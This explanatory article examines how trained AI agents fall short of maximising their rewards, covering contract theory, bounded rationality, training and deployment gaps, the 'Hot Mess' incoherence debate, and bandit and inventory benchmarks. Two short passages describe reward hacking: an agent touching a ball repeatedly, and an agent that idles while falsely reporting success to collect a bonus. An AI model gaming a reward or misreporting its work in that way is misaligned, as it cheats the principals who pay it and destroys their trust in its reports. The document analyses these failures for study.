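# Reward-maximising AI agents that optimise imperfectly, and how others should deal with them

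## What does it mean for a software agent to maximise a reward?

A reward-maximising agent is a computer program that chooses its actions to make a number, called its reward, as large as possible. Examples include programs that play poker or place advertisements, and many language-model agents, which are large language models that send messages and operate software tools to pursue a goal someone has given them. Economics and game theory have many results about what to pay parties that maximise something, how to bargain with them, and which rules they will follow. Most of those results assume that the maximiser finds the maximum. Programs built by training usually fall short of it, and how far they fall short matters to anyone who buys from them, hires them, competes with them or writes rules for them.

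### Reward, policy and return

The basic vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving feedback. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a loop in which the environment sends the agent an observation, and the agent uses it to update an internal state. In the simplest case, this state is a record of everything so far. A rule called the policy turns the state into an action, and the environment responds with the next observation. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting its weights.

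A reward function assigns a number to each step. The return is the sum of these numbers from a given moment onward, usually with later rewards counted for less: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent gets a slightly higher return by reaching it sooner. Both the environment and the policy may be random, so the quantity to maximise is the expected return, the average over everything that might happen. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

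The optimal behaviour therefore depends on details that are easy to overlook, such as the discount factor γ. Murphy gives the example of a short row of squares with a reward of 1 at one end. If γ = 1, an agent in the middle square does equally well by stepping towards the goal or away from it, since it can turn round later. If γ = 0.9, only the direct route is optimal.

An optimal policy can exist without anyone being able to find it. Every finite problem in which the agent sees the full state has at least one optimal policy, and standard methods can compute one if the designer knows the environment's rules and can list its states. Murphy calls the exact computation "wildly intractable" when the agent sees only part of the state.

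### The training reward, the prompt and the behaviour

"This agent maximises profit" can mean several things when the agent is a language model, and people often slide from one to another.

The claim may be about the training reward, which need not involve profit. Developers first train a language model to predict a large body of text, a stage that involves no reward in the sense above. Many then continue with reinforcement learning. For mathematics or code, the reward can be a simple check, such as whether the program passes its tests. For looser tasks, developers fit a second network, the reward model, to human comparisons of pairs of answers. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), where r is the score the reward model assigns. If A scores 1 higher than B, the rater has a 73% chance of preferring A. Training pushes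 the policy towards higher scores, which are predictions of what raters would like.

The statement that an agent maximises a reward may instead be a claim about its prompt. Suppose a company tells its purchasing agent to buy 500 chairs as cheaply as possible. The policy receives this instruction as part of its observation. The instruction affects which actions the policy chooses, but in ordinary use no part of the system computes a score from it or adjusts the weights because of it. How faithfully the purchases follow the instruction depends on how well earlier training taught the model to follow instructions.

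Saying that an agent maximises a reward may also be a claim about what its policy tends to bring about, which we can settle only by observation. Suppose the chair buyer was trained with raters' approval as its reward and told to get the lowest price. It might still accept the first offer below list price, and so get quick, modest discounts. Nobody could have deduced that behaviour from the training reward and the instruction together.

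Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) argue in *(Ir)rationality in AI* that language models look irrational because people evaluate them by measures that differ from their training goals. This mismatch explains some of the odd results, but it cannot explain why a policy scores below the achievable maximum on the reward its developers trained it on, or why it follows the right instruction badly.

Reward hacking is a separate problem from imperfect optimisation. Murphy describes a football-playing agent whose designers add a small reward for touching the ball; it may learn to touch the ball repeatedly and neglect the match. Such an agent optimises well, but its designers specified the wrong reward. Outsiders who know that reward can still predict the agent's behaviour. An agent that optimises imperfectly earns less than it could of the reward stated in its training signal or instructions.

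### Best responses and equilibrium

When a second party is present, an agent's best policy depends on what that party does. A best response is the action or policy with the highest expected payoff given everyone else's behaviour. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which each is a best response to the others, so no party can gain by changing only its own policy.

The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses a version in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is the best response to either choice by the other player, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

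An ε-best response is any action whose expected payoff is within ε of the best response's. Even a small ε can make a large difference to the outcome, as a second game from Conitzer and Oesterheld, the Traveler's Dilemma, shows. Two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality level from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as the lower of the two levels. Each agent earns that lower level, plus 4 if its own choice was the lower one, or plus 2 if the choices were equal.

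The only Nash equilibrium has both agents at quality 0, earning 2 each. Against a partner at 7, the best response is quality 6, which earns 10, while staying at 7 earns 9. Two agents that tolerate losing one point can therefore both stay at 7 and earn 9 each. Murphy warns more generally that payoffs when everyone plays an ε-best response can be very different from payoffs in an exact equilibrium. In this game, the difference benefits both agents. But Conitzer and Oesterheld expect typical learning algorithms to end up at quality 0, so the agents would reach the better outcome only if they still tolerated the small loss after learning.

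### A contract with three levels of effort

In a Stackelberg game, one party, called the leader, commits to a strategy, and another, called the follower, sees that commitment and then responds. For example, a shop posts a price and a customer decides whether to buy. The Stackelberg value is the most the leader can earn from a fixed commitment if the follower chooses its best response and breaks ties in the leader's favour.

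Contract theory studies a Stackelberg game of this kind. A principal offers payment that depends on results, and an agent then picks an action that the principal cannot observe. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) includes AI agents among its motivating cases. In one example, a brand that uses a generative model to run a marketing campaign could pay based on profit or audience engagement, whereas providers now mostly charge by the token or by subscription.

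Take a principal who earns 10 if a task succeeds and nothing if it fails. The principal pays the agent a bonus b on success and zero on failure. Paying nothing for failure gives up no profit when success and failure are the only outcomes, as *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts* (2023) notes. The agent has these options:

- idle, at cost 0, with no chance of success;
- work moderately, at cost 0.8, with a 0.4 chance of success;
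- work hard, at cost 3.2, with a 0.8 chance of success.

The agent's stated reward is its expected bonus minus a penalty for effort, which could represent the computing time that a careful attempt uses. For a bonus of b, the stated reward is 0 for idling, 0.4b − 0.8 for moderate work and 0.8b − 3.2 for hard work.

A perfect agent changes its action at a bonus where two of these expressions are equal. It switches from idling to moderate work at b = 2, where 0.4b = 0.8, and from moderate to hard work at b = 6, where the extra 0.4 chance of the bonus covers the extra cost of 2.4. Hard work already beats idling above b = 4, but moderate work is better for the agent until b reaches 6. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) gives the general formula for contracts that pay a fixed share of the reward. The agent switches at a share equal to the difference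 in cost divided by the difference in expected reward. Here the shares are 0.8/4 = 0.2 and 2.4/4 = 0.6 of the principal's reward of 10.

| Bonus b | Agent's payoff: idle | Moderate | Hard | Best response | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.4 | −2.4 | idle | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1.6 | moderate (tie with idle) | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | moderate | 2.4 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | hard (tie with moderate) | 3.2 |
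| 7 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | hard | 2.4 |

Between switching points, a higher bonus costs the principal more without buying extra effort. The principal's payoff therefore falls steadily as b rises and jumps up only where the agent changes action. Dütting and colleagues show that this holds for all contracts that pay a fixed share, so the cheapest way to obtain an action is always to pay the smallest amount at which the agent chooses it. The two candidates here are b = 2, where the principal earns 0.4 × (10 − 2) = 3.2, and b = 6, where it earns 0.8 × (10 − 6) = 3.2. Either bonus attains the Stackelberg value of 3.2.

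The agent prefers b = 6, where it earns 1.6, to b = 2, where it earns nothing. The principal could earn more than 3.2 if it could watch the agent and pay for effort directly. Hard work produces 8 in expected revenue at a cost of 3.2, and the principal could then keep the whole surplus of 4.8.

At both optimal bonuses, the agent is indifferent between two actions. At b = 2 it gains nothing by working, so the principal gets 3.2 only if we assume that it works anyway. This assumption matters little for a perfect agent. Dütting and colleagues give the usual justification, that a tiny change in the contract would make the agent strictly prefer the intended action. A bonus of 2.01, for example, does this and still leaves the principal with 3.196. An agent that plays ε-best responses needs a stronger incentive. At b = 7, it earns 2.0 from moderate work and 2.4 from hard work, so any agent with ε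 of 0.4 or more may choose either. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) studies the contract problem with this kind of agent.

When the parties meet repeatedly, regret is another way to measure the shortfall. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned over all past rounds by taking the best single action every time. If the bonus stays at 7 for 100 rounds and the agent works moderately throughout, it earns about 200. Hard work would have earned about 240, so its regret is about 40. A learning agent has no regret if its regret per round shrinks to zero as the rounds go on. Such an agent can still make many mistakes along the way, because the condition only concerns its long-run average.

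### Why theory assumes a perfect agent, and Simon's alternative

The assumption of perfect best response is attractive because it makes behaviour predictable from payoffs alone. In the contract game, the principal needs to know only the agent's costs and success chances. The principal can ignore the network's architecture, training history and prompt wording, because any two agents with the same payoffs will make the same choice, except when options tie. Without this assumption, the principal also has to know something about how the particular agent goes wrong.

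The prediction is not always so precise, because many games have several equilibria and payoffs alone do not determine which one the players will reach. Even finding one equilibrium can be computationally hard. Murphy notes that the general problem belongs to a class for which researchers suspect no efficient method exists. Leader-and-follower games with a single follower mostly avoid both difficulties, because the follower faces an ordinary maximisation problem. They therefore suit the theory well and are a fair place to test what happens when the follower maximises badly.

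The economist Herbert Simon made the classic objection in 1955. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he criticised the "economic man" of economic theory, who has ample knowledge of his options, stable preferences and the computational skill to find the best option every time. Simon wrote that such a chooser must attach a definite payoff to every possible outcome, rank all the payoffs consistently and, under the usual rule, know the probabilities. He saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity.

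Simon instead proposed a chooser who sets an aspiration level, the minimum outcome they consider satisfactory, and looks for an option that meets it. Someone selling a house might decide to accept an offer of at least $15,000. An obvious objection is that a rational seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000. Simon replied that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

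The saving in effort can be enormous. Simon estimated that a position in the middle of a chess game has about 10²⁴ legal continuations over the next eight moves by each side. When he looked only for a move leading to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of two positions he tried.

Simon later called this choice of a good-enough option satisficing, and the general idea is called bounded rationality. His 1955 paper uses only the phrase "approximate rationality". Competition Policy International, which reprinted the paper, dates "bounded rationality" to his 1957 book *Models of Man*. Later work added other departures from perfect choice, such as quantal response, in which better actions are more likely but never certain.

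In the contract game, a satisficing agent can respond to incentives differently from a perfect one. Suppose the agent has an aspiration level of 1 and considers actions that take less effort first. From b = 4.5 upward, moderate work reaches that level, so the agent never considers hard work. At b = 7 the principal earns 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, half of what a perfect agent would have delivered, and a larger bonus would reduce the principal's earnings further.

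An agent with limited means can be held to standards other than satisficing. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe a classification by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that includes calculative rationality, where the agent would eventually reach the best choice but possibly too late to use it, and bounded optimality, where the agent does at least as well as any other with the same computing resources. Bounded optimality is much more demanding than calculative rationality, and they concede that it is often difficult to attain. A trained policy can fall short of it because training may settle on one set of weights when another set, in a network of the same size, would have earned more reward.

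## Why does training on a reward seldom produce a policy that maximises it?

Training changes a policy in small steps. The software lets the agent act, records the reward its actions earned, and makes the better actions more likely. Training doesn't try every possible policy, so it may stop well short of the best one. The size of the gap depends on what the agent happened to try, what its network can represent, and whether the conditions and reward in training match those the agent meets later. Even a well-trained policy can lose reward through occasional mistakes when a task has many steps.

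### Untried actions and misleading samples

An agent that learns only from its own experience has to try an action to find out what it earns. In the contract game with a bonus of 7, hard work earns the agent 2.4 on average, moderate work 2.0 and idling 0. Suppose the agent knows none of this, tries each action once, and from then on picks whichever has the highest average payoff so far. The hard attempt fails one time in five. When it does, the average for hard work is −3.2, and since idling always yields 0, the agent never works hard again.

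The usual remedy is exploration, which means choosing some actions at random. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi count it among the behaviours that look irrational at the time but help an agent get more reward later. However, an agent that never stops picking at random in 5% of rounds loses about 0.05 per round in this game. Exploration also works badly when a reward depends on a long run of correct choices. An agent choosing at random that must get ten two-way choices right in a row succeeds, on average, once in 1,024 attempts. If a coding task rewards only a program that passes every test, and none of the model's attempts does, they all score zero and training can't favour one over another.

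An agent that tries every action can still settle on the wrong one if it tries each too few times. With a bonus of 7, a round of moderate work yields either 6.2 or −0.8, and a round of hard work yields either 3.8 or −3.2. Hard work yields 0.4 more on average, but the results vary so much that this difference takes many trials to detect. After 100 trials of each action, there is about a 19% chance that moderate work has the higher average. After 1,000 trials of each, the chance is about 0.2%. An agent with a single decision to learn can run that many trials, but most agents face far too many situations to visit each one a thousand times.

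Designers therefore rely on function approximation, in which a network estimates the value of an action in a new situation from its training on similar ones. The network may treat situations as similar when they call for different actions. Suppose that bonuses of 4 and 7 are equally common, and that a very small network responds to both in the same way. Moderate work then averages 1.4 over the two bonuses, and hard work averages 1.2. The network's best policy is to work moderately every time, which loses 0.4 whenever the bonus is 7. More data would not help, because the network cannot express the right policy. A larger network could, but it can also fit chance patterns in its training sample.

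### How deployment can differ from training

A policy may also maximise reward in training but not in deployment. Suppose an agent has correctly learned to work hard when the bonus is 7. After deployment the tasks are more difficult, and hard work succeeds 60% of the time instead of 80%. Hard work now earns 1.0 per round and moderate work still earns 2.0, so the agent will earn 1.0 less per round than it could unless it keeps learning.

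Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give a general method of accounting for such losses. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts optimally from then on. They call an action perfectly rational if it has the highest Q in the deployment environment. The rational value loss of a chosen action is the amount by which its Q falls short:

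loss = Q(s, best action) − Q(s, chosen action)

The expected rational value risk adds up the average loss at each of the H steps of an episode, over the situations the policy meets in deployment. By a standard identity, this sum equals the expected reward that the agent loses relative to an optimal policy. The empirical rational value risk is a similar sum that uses the training environment's Q and averages over the T training episodes. The rational risk gap is the difference between the two risks. In the example above, the agent's risk is 0 in training and 1.0 in deployment, so the gap is 1.0.

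Qian and colleagues split this gap into an extrinsic part, which comes from differences between the two environments, and an intrinsic part, which comes from learning on a limited and shifting sample. They prove an upper bound for each. The extrinsic part is at most

H·L·W(starting situations) + H²·L·(M + 1)·W(transitions)

W is the Wasserstein distance between training and deployment. If we picture each probability distribution as a pile of earth, W is the least average distance we must move the earth to turn one pile into the other. L measures how sharply the value can change between neighbouring situations, and M measures how quickly a change in the environment's rules leads the agent into different situations. A different starting point adds more to the bound the longer the episode lasts. Different rules add even more, because they displace the agent at every step and each displacement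 carries over to later steps, so doubling the length of the episode quadruples that part of the bound.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the intrinsic part is at most

H·N·√(2 log k) + 2·ΣC + 3H²·√(log(4H/δ) / 2T)

ΣC is the sum, over the steps, of the empirical Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the best-fitting value function in the class can match signs (+1 or −1) assigned at random to the situations in the training data. A class that matches random signs well can just as easily fit accidents in the data. The expression with N and k accounts for the training data coming from a series of earlier policies, the first of which acted at random. Here k is the number of available actions, and N measures how strongly a change of policy affects the values the agent encounters. Only the expression with T shrinks as training goes on, and halving it takes four times as many episodes.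 The bound would therefore stay positive even with unlimited training. The bound on the whole gap is twice the sum of the extrinsic and intrinsic bounds.

Nobody knows L, M and N for an agent of any complexity, so the bounds are more useful for showing what matters than for predicting a number. Qian and colleagues tested the direction of these predictions on a Deep Q-Network (DQN), a program that estimates Q with a neural network and picks the action with the highest estimate. The DQN played two games small enough for the researchers to compute the true Q exactly. In Taxi, which has 500 possible situations, a taxi must fetch a passenger and deliver them to the right landmark. In Cliff Walking, which has 48, the agent crosses a grid beside a cliff and loses 100 points if it falls.

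To create a difference between training and deployment, they replaced some of the agent's training moves with random ones and then evaluated it without this interference. A detour away from the cliff edge may be sensible when one move in ten is random, but it wastes steps once the random moves stop. As predicted, the gap grew as they raised the share of random moves from 0% to 70%. Domain randomisation, which varies the environment during training, reduced the gap in both games. So did several ways of restraining the network's complexity. One of these, ℓ₂ regularisation, penalises large weights, and they tried it at five strengths:

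| Penalty strength | Taxi: gap | Taxi: reward | Cliff Walking: gap | Cliff Walking: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.3 | −42.8 | 206.7 | −96.3 |
| 10⁻³ | 15.1 | −16.2 | 150.1 | −43.2 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 17.2 | −18.1 | 204.5 | −41.9 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 27.0 | −13.5 | 167.8 | −41.7 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 19.3 | −15.0 | 206.7 | −41.8 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 16.2 | −22.2 | 162.7 | −41.2 |

Qian and colleagues say their experiments fully agree with their hypotheses, which seems too strong. Each figure averages only five runs, and the gap of 35.3 for the unpenalised network in Taxi has a standard deviation of 22.9. In an appendix, they try a variant of the measure based on the situations an optimal policy would meet. They report that the gap fell as the environments diverged, yet call this consistent with their analysis.

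The gap indicates how far an outsider should trust an agent's training record, but it does not measure how badly the agent plays, as the table also shows. In Cliff Walking, a penalty of 10⁻⁴ more than halved the points lost but left the gap almost unchanged. An agent that idled at a bonus of 7 in both training and deployment would lose 2.4 per round and have a gap of zero. An outsider therefore still needs the training record to know how good the agent is.

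Rational value loss scores each action separately, an approach Qian and colleagues call "local and immediate". Q includes later rewards but is calculated as if the agent will make no later mistakes. Suppose one action leads to a reward of 10 if the agent gets the next step right and nothing otherwise, while another gives a reward of 6 for certain. If the agent gets the next step right only half the time, it would do better to take the 6. But the measure counts the risky action as perfectly rational and attributes the whole loss to the later mistake. It is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent makes plans it can carry out.

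Outside small games, no one knows the true Q. Qian and colleagues suggest using the agent's own estimates of Q instead. If those estimates are never wrong by more than η, this adds 2Hη to the bound. An agent that overrates moderate work will look rational by its own estimates, so someone has to check η independently.

### When other agents are learning too

Qian and colleagues' definitions require an environment with fixed rules during training and fixed rules during deployment. If the environment contains another agent that is also learning, its rules keep changing, and a policy may be out of date by the time training has found it. In rock-paper-scissors, if an agent learns to play paper against an opponent who favours rock, the opponent will soon learn to play scissors.

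A change by only one side can be enough. Suppose our agent has worked hard 100 times and moderately 100 times at a bonus of 7, with average payoffs of about 2.4 and 2.0. The principal notices the hard work and cuts the bonus to 5. Moderate work is now better, with a payoff of 1.2 against 0.8 for hard work. An agent that goes by its average past payoffs will still work hard for about 33 more rounds, until its average for hard work drops to 2.0. It will then switch between the two for a long time, because the old bonus still inflates both averages. It could forget old payoffs faster, but then it would learn from fewer trials and make more of the sampling errors described earlier.

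Qian and colleagues leave multi-agent systems to future work. They propose treating each agent's behaviour as a perfectly rational action plus a bounded deviation, and studying how far the deviations move the group from equilibrium. Price-setting algorithms that learn alongside each other raise the same difficulty.

### Predicting text and pursuing a goal

A language model has a further handicap because it was first trained to predict text. A perfect predictor reproduces the behaviour in its data, good and bad. Suppose that in the training text, 70% of workers who receive an offer like the bonus of 7 make a moderate effort and 30% work hard. A model that predicts these workers perfectly, and acts on its predictions, would earn 2.12 per round instead of a possible 2.4. More text of the same kind would make the predictions more accurate without raising the payoff.

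Telling the model to maximise its payoff helps if such instructions tend to precede better decisions in the training text. Reinforcement learning helps too, but the goal in a particular prompt may not resemble any of the tasks on which the model was rewarded. Some models name the better action and then take another, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) makes a more abstract version of this argument. It argues that a language model is not an optimiser until someone trains it to act as one. Systems that optimise a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all systems that evolve over time, so a system picked at random would almost surely not be one. The forum user RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, which language models plainly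 do. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, accepts this in a reply and says the point is that almost any useful property takes hard work to instil. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect that optimisation requires training, but not that it is harder to train than grammar.

Reward hacking, which exploits a badly written reward, can leave the principal worse off than imperfect optimisation does. Suppose the principal pays the bonus of 7 whenever the agent reports success, without checking. The best policy is to idle and report success every time, which earns 7 without any effort. An agent that misses this trick, works moderately and reports honestly earns only 2.0, but the principal is better off with it. Hägele and colleagues separate the two problems by splitting an agent's systematic error into how far it departs on average from the training objective and how far that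 objective departs from what the designers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their experiments, but they expect it to dominate as models become more capable if the reward is badly written, because greater capability reduces only the other errors.

### Small errors in long runs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A harmful continuation can therefore appear at any point, even if it is unlikely. If an agent has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake that ruins the task, it completes 82% of 20-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and 13% of 200-step tasks.

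This calculation treats mistakes as independent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that "a confused agent tends to stay confused", and predicts that reliability will fall faster than in proportion to the length of the task. Whether it does depends on what we hold constant. If the average number of mistakes per step stays the same, clustering concentrates them in fewer runs, so more runs finish without any mistakes and the failed runs contain more of them. An outsider who knows only the average error rate therefore cannot tell how many long tasks will succeed.

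It is also hard to tell afterwards where a run went wrong. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), researchers collected agent runs of 20 to 200 steps in software engineering, computer use and scientific work, and people marked the first mistake in each failed run. Automated judges had trouble even telling whether a run had failed, and all of them were biased towards either flagging correct runs or missing real failures. This difficulty also affects training, because a reward that arrives only at the end of a long run does not identify which step caused the failure.

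### Consistent and erratic errors

Two agents can lose the same amount of reward in different ways. One may make the same mistake every time, while the other makes a different mistake on each attempt or gets it right on some attempts. Hägele and colleagues measured this difference by giving models the same task at least 30 times and splitting the error:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of the answers around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same error and 1 if its errors have no systematic tendency.

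In the contract game with a bonus of 7, suppose hard work, the right answer, is scored as 1 and moderate work as 0. An agent that always works moderately has a bias² of 1, no variance and an error-incoherence of 0. An agent that works hard nine times in ten has a bias² of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, so its total error is only 0.10, but its error-incoherence is 90%. For any single task with two outcomes, error-incoherence equals the success rate, so a very good agent can have a high value.

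Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning and the number of actions. Because models reason for longer on harder questions, the researchers controlled for difficulty by splitting the attempts at each science question and each software repair at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably more erratic.

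*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a forum post, argues that this check is not enough. On many questions, a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the answer options than a short one can, so the pattern could come from the questions rather than the models. This objection matters little to someone who only needs to predict an agent, since long attempts would be less predictable either way. It matters more to a developer who hopes to fix the problem by changing the model. Hägele and colleagues found that instructing models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence, except in Sonnet 4, so length alone does not seem to be the cause.

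The results for model size are mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were less erratic on easy questions. On the hardest ones, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the results were noisy. The paper's abstract says that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", which RobertM criticises as selective emphasis. Sohl-Dickstein answers that two of three settings show a robust positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence. But one of those two is a survey in which 11 people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by impression, and the other is an artificial task. Only the third setting, which gave the mixed results above, measures real language models.

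The artificial task is still informative about training. Hägele and colleagues recorded 20,000 paths that a conventional optimisation program took towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict each step as a string of digits, then let each network take 2,048 steps of its own from 4,096 starting points. Larger networks predicted single steps better and followed the correct path for longer. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

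One likely reason is that in training each prediction started from a position on the optimiser's path, but in the test each network had to continue from wherever its own earlier steps had led. Small errors could then carry it to positions it had seldom seen, so the policy itself would create a difference between training and deployment.

RobertM notes that the small networks in this experiment missed the target because they lacked ability, so their bias does not resemble the pursuit of a wrong goal. The experiment also uses "variance" in an unusual sense, to mean the spread across starting points. The networks always took their most likely output, with no random draws, so anyone with a copy of the network could have predicted each path exactly.

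RobertM's broader complaint is that the paper's "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. A model with tiny errors can score as highly incoherent, and a broken one that always gives the same answer can score as perfectly coherent. A reply from the paper's side concedes that the term caused confusion and suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Sohl-Dickstein likewise says that the measure is separate from how often a model errs. He still maintains that erratic errors are better than consistent ones, because a model that departs erratically from its training goal will not pursue the same wrong goal in every copy and at every moment.

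Whether erratic error is better for another party depends on what that party is trying to do. Suppose a principal learns that an agent always works moderately for any bonus of at least 2. The principal can offer 2 and earn 3.2, as much as from a perfect agent. Suppose instead that at a bonus of 7 an agent works hard or moderately with equal probability. The principal can't predict the agent's next choice, however long it observes the agent. If the choices are independent, it can at least expect between 40 and 60 hard efforts in 100 rounds about 95% of the time. A firm with many small contracts can plan around that range, but it is of little use to a firm with a single large contract.

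Averaging also reduces erratic error but not consistent error. When Hägele and colleagues combined several answers from o4-mini to each science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the bias did not change. Averaging requires repeated attempts, so it does not work for an agent that has already sent the payment or deleted the file. If a company runs 100 copies of an agent with a consistent fault, all 100 will go wrong under the same conditions.

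Some errors that look random may be predictable once we know their cause. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another forum post, suggests that many of them happen because agents lose track of information from early in a long task. It proposes repeating that information just before the decision to see whether the error disappears, but reports no results. If this explanation is right, an observer who can read the whole transcript could anticipate some of these errors.

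Unpredictable behaviour may also be good strategy rather than an error. A commenter on RobertM's post points out that good players often randomise on purpose. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy picks each move at random with equal probability, because an opponent who could predict the next move would win every round.

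## How far from optimal are today's language-model agents?

To measure how much reward an agent loses, researchers need to know what the best policy would have earned, which can't be determined for most real jobs. They therefore test language-model agents on artificial tasks where they can compute the best policy, or at least a strong one. These tasks include pressing buttons with hidden payoffs, running a simulated import business, negotiating a supply contract and ordering restaurant meals in a made-up market. Performance ranges from nearly optimal to worse than a simple rule that ignores most of the available information.

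### Buttons with unknown payoffs

A multi-armed bandit is a task in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the payoff of the option it picked. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave a text version of this task to three of Google's Gemma2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They told each model that it was in a room with coloured buttons, listed the payoffs of earlier presses, and asked which button to press next. Each game had 5, 10 or 20 buttons and lasted 50 presses.

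For comparison, the researchers ran upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard bandit algorithm. UCB scores each button by its average payoff so far plus a bonus that shrinks each time it is pressed, and presses the button with the highest score. Untried buttons get the largest bonus, so UCB tries every button once before pressing any again.

The language models stopped exploring much sooner. With ten buttons, the two larger models tried 6.5 on average and the smallest tried four, and they tried hardly any new ones after the first ten presses. When the models had to answer without reasoning in writing first, all three sizes tried only about a quarter of the buttons. Schmied and colleagues call this failure greediness, meaning that the model sticks with the best of the few options it has tried. If the best button is as likely to be skipped as any other, a model that tries 6.5 out of ten on average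 has a 35% chance of never pressing it.

Schmied and colleagues also wrote histories in which one button appeared again and again. The smallest model chose that button up to 96% of the time, regardless of its reward, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time. They call this frequency bias and suspect that it comes from training on text prediction.

The researchers measured the knowing-doing gap by asking the 27-billion-parameter model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculation identified the right button in 87% of decisions, but it pressed that button in only 21% of those cases. In 58% of them (64% according to the paper's introduction), it pressed the button with the highest score among those it had already tried. Under the researchers' definitions, these two buttons can differ only if the right one is one the model has never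 pressed. Most of this gap is therefore greediness again, because the model works out that it should try a new button but presses a familiar one.

In the contract game, an agent with the same habit can come close to its own maximum while the principal, who relies on it, does badly. Suppose the bonus is 7 and the agent always states correctly that hard work pays best, but works hard only 21% of the time and moderately otherwise. The agent earns 2.08 per round instead of 2.4, a loss of 13%, while the principal earns 1.45 instead of 2.4, a loss of 40%.

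### What training on the task repaired

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models on bandits by reinforcement learning. The models wrote their reasoning and pressed a button, and training made the reasoning and presses that led to high payoffs more likely. After 30,000 updates, both models had lower regret. The smallest model tried 12% more buttons than before training, though it had tried fewer partway through. Its frequency bias fell from 70% to 35% for histories with few repetitions, but stayed high for histories with many.

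Other changes helped more. Giving the model an extra reward of 1 during training for each untried button raised the share of buttons it tried from 50% to 70%. The simplest change was to make the agent press every button once at the start, which brought the 27-billion-parameter model close to UCB without any training on the task. The model could evidently choose well once it had the data, and its main weakness was gathering them. Training the smallest model to imitate 32,000 games played by UCB also brought its regret near UCB's.

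Reinforcement learning also improved play at noughts and crosses. It raised the smallest model's average result against a random player from 0.15 to 0.75, on a scale where 1 means winning every game. Against a strong search program, the model went from losing nearly every game to drawing. It played at a high level only when the prompt listed the legal moves.

Gemma2 dates from 2024, and even its largest version is small by current standards, so these percentages should not be applied to newer models. UCB is also not quite the upper limit the researchers take it to be. In the games with 20 buttons, the two larger models had lower regret than UCB after 50 presses, because UCB uses 20 of them to try each button once. Schmied and colleagues fairly call this an artefact of the short games, but exploring less can also be the better policy in a short game.

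### Correct diagnoses and bad orders

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested for the knowing-doing gap in four much newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5. Each model managed the stock of an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. Every week it read a dashboard of stock levels, sales, freight prices, port delays and supplier reports, placed an order and explained its reasoning. Sea freight cost $4 per unit and took three weeks, while air freight cost $15 per unit and arrived the following week. Each unit of unmet demand cost $20.

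Six conditions hidden from the agent drove these costs: demand, the supplier's health, freight prices, congestion at the port, product quality and the state of a canal. Each switched at random between normal and troubled states. The dashboard gave only noisy signs of them, and some signs were misleading. The supplier's scorecard, for instance, was always one grade too high. Because nothing the agent did affected these conditions, the researchers could replay the same 26 weeks for every model.

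They scored each run between two reference policies. The lower one is a textbook rule that ignores all the warning signs and orders enough each week to bring stock, including goods in transit, up to about 93 units. The upper one is a Bayesian program. It keeps a probability for every hidden state, updates those probabilities each week from the dashboard, simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the order that costs least on average. The score is:

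skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of Bayesian program)

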